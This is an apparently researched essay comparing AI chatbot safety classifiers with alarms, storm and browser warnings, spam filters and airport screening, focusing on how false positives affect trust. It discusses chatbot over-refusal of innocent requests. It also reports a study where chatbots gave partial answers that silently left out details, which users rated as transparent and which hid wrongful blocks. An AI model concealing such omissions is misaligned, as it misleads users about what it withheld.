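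Müller's participants did not judge misses more harshly after seeing false alarms. Misses that were relatively hard to avoid received an average rating of 66.2 in an experiment without false alarms and 65.3 in one with them. But these participants could see the misses they were rating, which users of a weapons filter seldom can.

A few errors can also strongly affect an overall impression. Participants rated both the individual photographs in each series and the series as a whole. For series with false alarms, the ratings of individual photographs averaged 84.3, but the ratings of the whole series averaged 78.8. The gap was about twice as large for series with misses, and there was almost no gap for series with perfect detection. A user looking back on a month with a chatbot may likewise judge it more harshly than the individual exchanges would justify.

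Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested how drivers use warnings under time pressure rather than how they rate an aid from the outside. They showed 46 young drivers dashcam clips that all contained a hazard, such as a car pulling out. In some clips, beeps started between half a second before the hazard appeared and a tenth of a second after. The beeps helped drivers locate the hazard faster, even though a fifth of the clips in that part of the experiment had no warning.

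In a second experiment, with 48 other drivers, only half the clips contained a hazard and some of the beeps were false. Each driver heard at least 20 false alarms. The warnings no longer helped drivers detect hazards faster, whether the beeps were right 80% of the time or only half the time. Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers ignored the warnings once some of them were false. But hazards were also half as common as in the first experiment, so the false alarms may not be the only cause. The drivers were already finding more than nine in ten hazards without help, which left little room for improvement. Nobody asked them whether they trusted the system, and a driver can ignore a beep without having an opinion on how many hazards the system misses.

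Song and Wolfe also describe earlier research on driving that distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary ones. An alarm is unnecessary if nothing bad happens but the driver can see a plausible reason for it, as when a pedestrian steps toward the curb and then stops. Unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false alarms do, and drivers tend to think better of the systems that produce them. If the same is true of chatbots, a filter should lose less credibility by blocking a question about toxins than by blocking a greeting.

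People also trust a good aid more when they get feedback on their decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort products into faulty and intact ones with help from an aid. For half of them, the aid was better at this than they were. These students trusted the aid only about as much as they trusted themselves, and used it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased both their trust in the aid and their use of it. Students whose aid was worse than they were used it too much, even with feedback.

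### Telling people what to expect

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the trade-off between false alarms and misses with 70 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers gave it two settings with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.00) and the same accuracy (83%). One setting flagged 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines, while the other flagged 24% and missed 10%. Every participant used both settings, and half were told the false alarm rate before using each one.

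Doubling the false alarm rate did not significantly change how much people trusted the aid. Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more than those who did not, whichever setting they used. The difference was modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). This may be because people mind false alarms less when they expect them, but hearing more about how the aid worked could also have raised their trust.

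The false alarm rate made no difference to trust, but participants may not have noticed many of the extra false alarms. They got no feedback while using the aid, and they were beginners, who may take a false alarm for a real detection, as Knocton and colleagues point out. People rarely fail to notice when a chatbot refuses an innocent question. For companies that set low thresholds, the experiment is therefore better evidence that a low threshold does not in itself harm trust than that visible mistakes do not harm it.

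The false alarms also had harmful effects that the trust ratings did not reflect. With the cautious setting, participants were slightly worse at telling mines from harmless objects than they had been without the aid in a late round, and less confident in their own judgment. When the aid flagged more images, participants who did not know the rate became more inclined to report a mine, even though mines were no more common, while those who knew the rate changed less. In this experiment, people who were unaware of the false alarms tended to follow the aid rather than stop relying on it.

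### People who are refused

Unlike operators, who use an alarm to help them do a job, chatbot users meet a safety filter as an obstacle. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how users react to refusals. They had 480 people in the United States each judge eight exchanges with a chatbot, 3,840 in all. Before each exchange, participants read a question and a motive they should imagine having for asking it. For a request for classic jokes, for example, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted book or to find material to offend people with. The chatbot then gave one of five prepared kinds of reply, from a full answer to a flat refusal.

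The table compares four of these replies with a full answer on seven-point scales. Full answers averaged 5.52 for satisfaction, 2.30 for frustration, 5.35 for transparency and 5.96 for ethical appropriateness.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
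| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

In a partial answer, the chatbot discusses the subject in general terms and leaves out usable details without disclosing the omission. On every measure in the table, partial answers did less than half the damage of a flat refusal. Giving reasons for a refusal helped much less with satisfaction and frustration, but made a large difference to perceived transparency. Zheng and colleagues adapted their three kinds of open refusal from Wester and colleagues (2024), whom they also cite for the finding that refusals without a reason are especially frustrating.

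Participants rated vague answers that hid their limits as at least as transparent as refusals that gave reasons. They may have been rating how smoothly the exchange went rather than how much the chatbot disclosed. A partial answer can also keep a user from noticing a false positive. A user with an innocent purpose still doesn't get the details but has less cause to complain, so complaints fall even though the filter makes the same decisions.

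The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. They depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations about how much the chatbot should share. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. They seem to have judged the chatbot as customers, understandably, since the questionnaire asked how satisfied and frustrated they were and how helpful the reply had been for their stated purpose. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants had stayed in their roles.

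Half the participants used chatbots that refused all four innocent requests and fully answered all four malicious ones, so they saw both false positives and misses. The study did not ask them whether they thought such safeguards protect anyone. The closing questionnaire was meant to cover general attitudes to safeguards, but its questions were about which kinds of request chatbots should refuse. The closest measure was the rating of ethical appropriateness, for which participants were told to weigh helpfulness against possible harm, but it applied to a single reply rather than to what the safeguard achieves.

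Answers to even a direct question might have been hard to interpret, because none of the misses was dangerous. The requests were mild, such as how vaccines work or what a balanced diet does for people, and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. A participant who pretended to be planning a misleading speech about vaccines received an ordinary explanation of vaccines. That is a miss under the experiment's rules, but few people would conclude from it that a filter against chemical weapons doesn't work.

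Some safeguards can interrupt people and gain their trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version asked for the user's approval before sending a message only if a detector found something in it that might be private. Another asked every time, and a third never asked. Users of the selective version trusted the agent more and worried less about their privacy than users who had to approve every message. They also felt more in control and were better at spotting messages that gave away private information.

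The privacy detector is meant to help the user it interrupts, and it shows them the suspicious message and lets them send it anyway, so a mistaken warning delays them by only a few seconds. A blocked chatbot user usually can't overrule the filter, which is mainly meant to protect other people. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is also between kinds of agent, so it does not measure how users react when a particular warning turns out to be wrong.

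### Operators can check, and blocked users cannot

Operators in alarm experiments can check the gauge, luggage or sonar image themselves. If they distrust the aid, they check more often, which researchers can measure as a loss of reliance. A blocked chatbot user has nothing comparable to check, and can't choose whether to comply because the filter has already stopped the answer. The laboratory measures of trust therefore have no exact equivalent in the behavior of blocked users.

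Those who rely on a weapons filter are mostly people other than the chatbot's users. An official who reads that a company has installed one may decide that no further rules are necessary, and a citizen may stop worrying about the danger. Both relax because the alarm is silent, even if neither has ever used the chatbot. They may hear about false positives from users or the news, but not about the harmless requests that went through. The participants in the alarm experiments were mostly students who worked with the aids themselves, so their behavior is uncertain evidence of how officials or newspaper readers would respond.

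The experiments also differ from chatbot use in how many errors people see. Dixon and colleagues' aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, and Song and Wolfe's drivers heard 20 or more false beeps in one session. At the block rates Anthropic reports, most chatbot users will see a false positive only occasionally. People can learn to ignore a warning after many false alarms, but a single one may have little effect or even the opposite effect, as it did in White and Eiser's story about a nuclear plant.

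Satisfaction is a poor substitute for perceived efficacy, which is how far a person believes that a safeguard prevents harm. A toxicologist who is furious with a filter because it seems to stop everything may rate it low on satisfaction but high on protection. A user who gets a pleasant partial answer may be satisfied without knowing that a filter exists. Most people might still give similar ratings on both, since annoyed people often think badly of a product in every respect. Zheng and colleagues measured only satisfaction, so their data cannot show whether the two ratings are related.

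Researchers could test without much difficulty whether wrongful refusals change people's belief that a filter works. They could let people use a chatbot for ordinary tasks, wrongly block requests from a random subset, and then ask everyone to estimate how many of 100 people seeking help with a weapon the filter would stop. Separate questions would ask whether the filter was annoying, unfair or inaccurate. The researchers could also vary whether the blocked request was a borderline question or a greeting, and whether the company had announced beforehand that it was being deliberately cautious. Another group could read a news story about the same block, which is how an official might learn of it.

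People who lower their estimate of how many attacks a filter stops after seeing it block a harmless request may be reasoning soundly, because a false positive is real evidence against a filter of doubtful quality. A clearer test would use participants who already have trustworthy test results showing how many attacks the filter stops. One more blocked homework question should barely change their estimates, so a sharp drop would mean they had drawn a conclusion that the false positive does not support. Paying participants for accurate estimates, much as Dietvorst and colleagues paid theirs for accurate forecasts, would help separate beliefs about the filter from irritation with it.

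## How people act after false alarms from storm warnings, browser warnings and spam filters

Many participants in the alarm experiments got dozens of false alarms in a single session and had little to lose. People who live where tornadoes are common hear far fewer warnings, but ignoring a correct one can kill them. About three-quarters of the tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms, so tornado warnings are a good way to study whether false alarms reduce trust in everyday life.

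Tornado warnings protect people only if people act on them, so false alarms can make warnings less effective because people learn to ignore them. A safety classifier blocks a request whether or not anyone trusts it, so distrust does not lower its catch rate. How people respond to warnings is also only indirect evidence of what they believe. Someone may not take shelter because the last five warnings were false alarms, yet still think that forecasters would detect any tornado that came.

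### Do people stop taking shelter?

A "cry wolf" effect occurs when false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no sign of it, but *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found a large effect in US tornado records from 1986 to 2004. The paper compared areas by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out false (one minus precision). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

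The extra deaths may plausibly have occurred because people had stopped paying attention to warnings, but this is an inference, since casualty records do not show how people responded. The analysis accounted for tornado strength and frequency and for how early the warnings arrived, but places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be dangerous for other reasons.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010 in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events, each within about a month of the event. They estimated that people's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

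Yet the people interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 (never) to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share of false warnings did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict who took action. Any effect false alarms had on behavior therefore did not depend on people noticing how many there were.

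Some people in counties with high false alarm ratios may have stayed put simply because the storm outside looked weak. Each county's ratio included the year of the event itself, and two of the 17 events were false alarms. With only 17 events, the ratio could also take at most 17 different values, however many people the researchers interviewed in each place. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

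In a larger study, by contrast, the share of a county's warnings that were false did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and matched their answers to five years of local warnings. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the real average was about 87%. Roughly three in ten lived in a county where every warning had been false.

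By the usual 95% margin of error, Lim and colleagues' figures suggest that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio cuts the odds of acting by about 6% at most. That is a third of the earlier estimate, so the paper is evidence against an effect as large as the earlier study found. Both studies might still be right if false alarms do their damage early, since a few more may make no difference where seven warnings in eight are already false.

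In the Southeast, people who believed that false alarms were frequent were, if anything, slightly more likely to report taking action. *Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) reports that an earlier online survey of 640 students found the opposite. The odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each extra point in the false alarm ratio that students perceived. Neither result shows cause and effect. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often, which would explain the Southeast result even if false alarms encouraged no one to act.

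The most useful result on perceived efficacy in the southeastern surveys comes from a question about how accurate tornado alerts were. Lim and colleagues found that the average answer was about 65%, and that answers were almost unrelated to people's estimates of the false alarm ratio (correlations of 0.08 and 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Respondents who thought false alarms were common were about as likely as others to call the alerts inaccurate. The weak correlations may partly reflect noise, since the answers varied widely and many people were probably guessing.

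### Near misses

People may report so few false alarms partly because they count them differently from forecasters. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or period, or if nobody can confirm that a tornado occurred. It has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false, so residents have to judge from what they see. A family that watches a funnel cloud pass overhead without touching the ground may well decide that the warning was right and they were lucky.

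When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning of something that did not happen. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, ranging from a spotter's honest mistake to a deliberate lie. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. In a simple comparison, people who thought of false alarms as unjustified reported slightly more of them, but the researchers interpreted their fuller analysis as showing the opposite.

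AI companies, by contrast, can count fewer false positives than their users do. A dark sky can also make a false storm warning seem reasonable, but a user whose harmless question is blocked sees nothing that would explain the block.

People can welcome false alarms about tornadoes. Lim and colleagues' respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a warning proved false than during it, by 1.63 and 1.38 points on a five-point scale, and no more anger. More than half (58%) said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People may give the answer that sounds responsible, so these figures probably overstate their willingness to follow future warnings. But the relief is easy to believe, because a tornado that never arrives is good news. A blocked chatbot user gets no such relief, so tornado research is a poor guide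 to how annoying a false positive will be.

*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, an article in Nautilus, describes Carnation, a town where the siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it sounded now, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." In alarm researchers' terms, she has stopped complying with the alarm. It is unclear from her comment whether she also doubts that the siren would sound in a real emergency.

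### Trust in the forecasters

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) come closer to measuring belief in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. They found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. In an earlier conference summary, Ripberger and colleagues compared an internet survey of 4,006 residents of tornado-prone regions with the official record of warnings. Residents' impressions of accuracy partly reflected the record where they lived.

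The cry wolf theory predicts this chain from errors to distrust to inaction, but each link is a correlation, and the last one relies on what people say they would do. Trust could also affect how many errors people report. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms, perhaps because they forgave or forgot failed forecasts. The researchers' idea of accuracy covers both false alarms and missed tornadoes, so the link between accuracy and trust does not show whether false alarms make people expect more misses.

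### Warning less often

If false alarms reduce trust, forecasters could preserve it by issuing fewer warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this idea in a game about icy roads. Students managed a company that could salt the roads each night for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They saw a forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid recommended salt. Each student played 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, according to *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014).

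| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that were false | Freezes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 18 of 18 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 16 of 18 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 12 of 18 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 7 of 18 |

Given the costs in the game, 20% was the best threshold. Players followed the advice more at the two middle settings than at the extremes, and they made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. The cry wolf effect was small, and lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality.

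Trust in the forecasts, however, rose as false alarms became rarer, even though the aid missed more freezes and the players learned each night's temperature. People who trust a system more when it raises fewer false alarms may therefore be trusting a worse system. The researchers asked about trust in general, so the results do not show that the players believed the aid caught more freezes.

Showing players the probability of freezing next to the advice worked better. These players made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and followed the advice more closely than players who saw the advice alone. Advice to salt the roads seems wrong after a mild night, but a stated 25% chance of freezing still seems reasonable.

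American forecasters have tried issuing fewer warnings. In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite what LeClerc calls extremely timely and accurate warnings. A later survey found that frequent sirens had desensitized many residents. *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the survey was a key reason for a new focus on false alarms. Between 2011 and 2015 the national false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%.

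The small change in the ratio meant a large change in the number of false alarms and missed tornadoes. If every detected tornado had one correct warning, false alarms fell from about 203 to about 135 per 100 tornadoes, while misses rose from 25 to 42. Forecasters avoided about four false alarms for each additional miss. An emergency manager told the newspaper that not all the missed storms were cause for concern and that the weakest tornadoes were the most troublesome.

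Whether it is worth missing more storms to reduce false alarms depends on how strong the cry wolf effect is. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt. Even Simmons and Sutter, who found a large effect, concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties this way, because the gain from fewer false alarms and the loss from more misses would roughly cancel out.

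The harm from lost trust probably also depends on how often real threats appear. Sawada and colleagues built a computer model of flood warnings in which each false alarm lowers public trust and each correct warning raises it. The model assumes this cry wolf effect, so it is not evidence that the effect exists. In the model, trust matters more where floods are rare, because forecasters who have lost it get few chances to win it back. AI companies get even fewer chances, because the public seldom hears when a classifier correctly blocks something.

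Officials sometimes blame false alarms for people ignoring warnings, with little evidence. In October 2018, floods killed 15 people in the Aude, a department in southwestern France. Forecasters raised the alert from orange, the second-highest level, to red only after several towns were under water. *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) recounts that an interior ministry representative said on television that the orange level was weak because authorities use it so often that people no longer take it into account. A French risk institute then counted three earlier orange alerts for rain and flooding in the Aude that year. The latest, a few days before, had come with rain that soaked the ground and probably made the floods worse, so it was a reason for more caution. Residents may still have been tired of alerts, perhaps counting those for thunderstorms as well. But the clearest failure that night was that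 the red alert came too late, which is closer to a miss than to a false alarm.

### Clicking past browser warnings

Web browsers can record what people do after a warning, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some warned about sites suspected of spreading malicious software or stealing passwords (phishing). Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is private and leads to the right site, often for a harmless reason such as an expired certificate.

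| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | about 25% |
| Firefox, SSL | about 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can be effective in practice. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, gave its article on the same data a gloomier headline, *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The figure is accurate because of the words "up to", but the site chose the worst of four figures and attributed it to fatigue. Akhawe and Felt had left the cause open, writing in a passage the article quotes that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones, which could lead to fatigue.

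If nearly all SSL warnings are false, users who click through them are nearly always right to do so, and a high click-through rate mainly shows that the browser warns too often. The same users might still heed a warning they had reason to believe. In slides on Chrome's warnings, Felt reports that users clicked through fewer than 5% of warnings about malicious downloads, and lists keeping false positives low as one of the challenges.

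False alarms may help explain why people heed malware warnings more than SSL warnings. They don't explain well why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, since both groups visit much the same websites. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues suspected that the warnings' design caused the difference, so they tested six versions in Chrome, recording 130,754 appearances. They examined the images, the number of steps before a user could proceed, and the style.

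A later redesign used visual cues to steer people toward the safe choice. After Google released it with Chrome 37, the share of SSL warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign changed behavior without making the warnings more accurate, and its designers reported that they had failed in their other goal of helping people understand the danger. Click-through rates are therefore weak evidence of what people believe about a safeguard.

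Google has also tried to remove false warnings. Acer and colleagues (*Where the Wild Warnings Are*, 2017) examined reports of certificate errors from Chrome users and traced more than half to the user's own device or network, for example a computer clock set to the wrong date. Chrome's developers then changed the browser to deal with several of these causes. It is not clear whether this led people to heed the remaining warnings more, which a test of the cry wolf effect would need to measure.

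Correct warnings can also look false. Attackers sometimes break into a respectable website and use it to spread malicious software, and browsers warn about such sites until their owners clean them up. A regular visitor has good reason to think the site is safe and will easily take the warning for a mistake. People may therefore believe that a browser gives more false alarms than it does.

### Spam filters and the junk folder

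A spam filter is more like a safety classifier than a storm or browser warning is, because it acts without waiting for the user to decide. Its designers usually treat losing a wanted message as much worse than letting junk into the inbox. Deleting an advertisement takes a second, but someone who never sees a job offer may lose the job without learning why.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, put numbers on the difference. If a filter deletes whatever it blocks, they counted one lost message as being as bad as 999 pieces of spam. If it returns the message and asks the sender to try another address, the ratio falls to 9, and if it only marks the message as spam, the ratio is 1. For a cost ratio λ, the filter should block a message only when:

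Probability of spam > λ / (1 + λ)

That gives thresholds of 99.9%, 90% and 50%. The same classifier can use a much lower threshold if its mistakes are easy to repair. With a chemical weapons filter, unlike a spam filter, missing a dangerous request does more harm than blocking a harmless one.

Early email users worried about losing mail to filters, but spam bothered more of them. In a 2003 survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, 30% of email users were concerned that filters might block messages they wanted, and 23% that filters might block messages they sent. But 70% said that spam, which they could see whenever filters missed it, had made being online unpleasant or annoying.

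Spam filters have since become very accurate, according to their makers. Google reported in July 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. In October 2023 it said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. The 2015 inbox figure depends on how much wanted mail people get, so it does not measure the share of spam that the filter misses. Google also cannot easily count wanted messages that their recipients never find.

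One wanted message in 2,000 is about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's later classifiers block, yet few people seem to call spam filters theater. People may keep using filters they don't trust, since email services turn them on by default, but the contrast suggests that the number of mistakes does not fully explain why people call a safeguard theater.

The junk folder might be one reason people still trust spam filters after false alarms, because it shows that the filter works and makes its errors easy to fix. Anyone who opens the folder can see hundreds of correct catches around the one mistake, and can move the mistaken message back to the inbox. A chatbot user whose request is wrongly blocked sees only the mistake and usually cannot reverse it.

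The idea that the spam folder builds trust in the filter is still a conjecture. The closest evidence is the product-sorting experiment, in which feedback raised students' trust in a good aid, but those students were not reading email. The folder also may not matter much, because many people rarely open it and email services reject a lot of spam before it gets there. Apart from the folder, spam filters also have the advantage of protecting the same person they inconvenience.

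An email service could test whether seeing the spam its filter catches sustains users' belief in the filter. It could randomly assign users to get a weekly list of what the filter had caught, an easier way to recover lost messages, or neither, and then ask them to estimate how much of the spam sent to them the filter stops. If the list raised those estimates and easier recovery only reduced annoyance, that would indicate that belief in the filter depends on seeing its correct catches.

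## Airport screening: travelers' opinions and covert tests

A spam folder shows people some of what their filter catches, but travelers at an airport checkpoint mostly see lines, searches and false alarms, and they can't tell how many weapons get through. Government auditors have a better idea, because they send testers through with hidden weapons and count how often the screeners find them. Airports are therefore one of the few places where researchers can compare what people think of a safeguard with how well it does in tests.

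### Body scanners and their false alarms

From September 2010 to July 2011, the German government tested two millimeter-wave body scanners at Hamburg airport. Software marked anything unusual on a simple outline of a body so that an officer could check it by hand. The government confirmed the results in *Erfolgloser Feldtest mit Körperscannern in Hamburg* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2011), its answers to questions from opposition lawmakers. In 49% of checks, the scanners raised an unnecessary alarm, usually over something such as a fold in the clothing. In another 5%, they raised an alarm that nobody could explain, which the government also counted as false. They found a real object in 15% of checks and raised no alarm in 31%.

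More than half of all passengers therefore set off a false alarm. If the scanners missed nothing, about 64% of passengers with nothing on them set one off.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, collected results from other trials:

| Trial | Scanner | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 809,000 passengers | millimeter wave, read by software | 54% |
| Rome and Milan | millimeter wave, read by software | 23% |
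| Seattle, 1996 | millimeter wave, read by people | 31% |
| The Seattle images again, 2000 | millimeter wave, read by early software | 17% or 38.5%, depending on the setting |
| Manchester, more than 2.5 million passengers | X-ray | under 5% |

L-3 Communications, which made the German and Italian scanners, said the results differed because the countries chose different settings. The Seattle images partly support this, since changing the setting alone more than doubled the false alarms. But ProPublica had no catch rates to compare with these figures, so a low false-alarm rate could mean either a better scanner or a more lenient one.

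The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, refused to release its own false-alarm rate, citing national security. ProPublica commissioned a Harris poll instead. Of 367 recent flyers who had gone through a body scanner, about 11% (about 40 people) said officers had patted them down even though they had nothing on them. Harris warned against generalizing from such a small group.

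Some of the false alarms were a side effect of protecting privacy. Early scanners showed officers an image of the passenger's body, and officers could learn to recognize sweat. After a public outcry, many countries switched to software that shows only an outline. France found that the software raised more false alarms than officers did, and decided not to deploy the scanners. The scanners also don't save their images, so engineers had little real data for training the software to recognize harmless pockets.

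The Hamburg trial measured the scanner's false alarms, which passengers could see, but not how often it missed something. Citing an earlier government answer, the lawmakers noted that officers had not searched the 31% of passengers who set off no alarm to check the scanner's results. The police ran separate laboratory tests. According to ABC News, the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, said that the technology was not yet suitable for general use "despite the high detection performance." His ministry blamed the alarms on the software and on its own demanding detection requirements, and explained the link between those requirements and the alarms with the same curve that Loukides used for AI guardrails. It postponed the scanners because they were inaccurate and slow, but maintained that they could improve security.

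Others linked false alarms to doubts about whether screening worked. The Local's *'Naked' body scanners a failure, police union says* (2011) quotes a police union leader, Witthaut, who complained about the false alarms and also said that such measures had not improved security at German airports. The interior ministry denied that the scanners had failed. Witthaut may have had other grounds for doubting them, and the union stood to benefit from his proposed remedy, having enough trained police officers. His comments still come close to arguing that a safeguard doesn't protect anyone because it raises too many false alarms. The story spread in that form, including in a blog post that Schneier (2011) titled *German Police Call Airport Full-Body Scanners Useless*.

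Germany later brought the scanners back. New software had already cut the alarm rate by about five percentage points during the trial. By June 2014, 14 scanners were in use at six airports, most of them the same model as in Hamburg. In *Ausbau von Körperscannern an Flughäfen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014), the government told parliament that detection had improved in laboratory tests while unnecessary alarms had fallen. If so, the scanners had become more accurate, not just more lenient. Officers could also usually limit their search to the spot the scanner marked, so each false alarm inconvenienced the passenger less.

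The size of the drop in false alarms is not public. By late 2017 Germany had 213 scanners, and lawmakers asked for the average error rate of a newer model. In *Betrieb von Körperscannern auf deutschen Flughäfen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017), the government replied that alarms depended on whether passengers emptied their pockets and stood still. It said the new model had greatly reduced full searches but gave no figure. It also said that passengers had reacted well but that it did not collect their reactions systematically, so its answers don't show whether fewer false alarms made people trust the scanners more.

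### What covert testers got through

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). This is the best-known figure about American airport security. Allowing for chance in so small a sample, the true failure rate in tests like these was probably between 88% and 99%.

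The number came from officials who had been briefed on the results, and the official account is much vaguer. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, ran the tests. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) told a Senate subcommittee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports, although ABC had written of "dozens" of airports. He could not give a failure rate because the government classifies the results, any analysis of trends and the specific weaknesses as Secret. But he said that the testers were auditors with no special training, and that equipment, procedures and people had all failed.

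In other rounds of testing, officials have also admitted to serious problems, and the numbers have become public only when someone leaked them.

| Reported | What the inspector general tested | Public description | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | an earlier generation of body scanners | significant vulnerabilities | not public |
| 2014 | checked baggage | no improvement since 2009, despite over $550 million in spending | not public |
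| 2015 | checkpoints at eight airports | "disappointing and troubling" | 96%, leaked |
| 2017 | screeners, equipment and procedures | vulnerabilities in all three | about 80%, leaked |
| 2025 | checkpoints | serious vulnerabilities | not public |

The 2017 figure comes from an ABC News source, as reported by International Airport Review. People outside the government can't confirm the apparent improvement since 2015 without knowing how many tests there were and whether they were equally hard. European Commission inspectors also got weapons or dangerous objects through passenger screening at Frankfurt airport in half of their attempts in 2014, according to press reports that lawmakers cite in *Qualität der Personenkontrolle auf Flughäfen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2015).

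A checkpoint that misses many weapons might still prevent attacks, because the risk of being caught may deter someone who doesn't know in advance which attempts will work. These results therefore do not mean that 96% of terrorists would succeed. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, makes this argument in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), a Newsweek article for the TSA's 25th anniversary. He points out that hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government began screening every passenger, though the article notes that screening does not explain the whole drop.

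A traveler who decided in 2015 that screening caught very little would have been right about the tests, but only by luck if the sole evidence was a needless pat-down. False alarms could have caused some of the misses in one way. A scanner's alarm only shows an officer where to look, and officers who repeatedly find nothing may start to search less carefully, much as people in the alarm experiments complied less with aids that often gave false alarms. Roth listed human error among the causes but did not tell the Senate whether false alarms had contributed to it.

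After the leak, the department reassigned the TSA's acting director, according to the ABC report that Schneier (2015) quotes in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*. Years of secret findings had not had such consequences. The agency's own tests had already shown much the same failures, Roth told a House subcommittee, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, and Roth considered it justified. But it also means that the public learns about misses mainly through leaks, which are more likely to reveal an alarming number than a reassuring one.

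### Behavior detection

The TSA also trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2015 the program, Screening Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), had more than 2,800 employees. When an officer mistakes a nervous flyer for a terrorist, the false positive is very visible, but the main official criticism of SPOT was that nobody had shown it worked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the program several times. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) found that the TSA was still trying to validate its methods, which it had begun testing in October 2003. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who tried to spot deception from behavior did no better than chance, or only slightly better. By then the TSA had spent about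 $900 million on the program, and GAO advised it to limit further funding.

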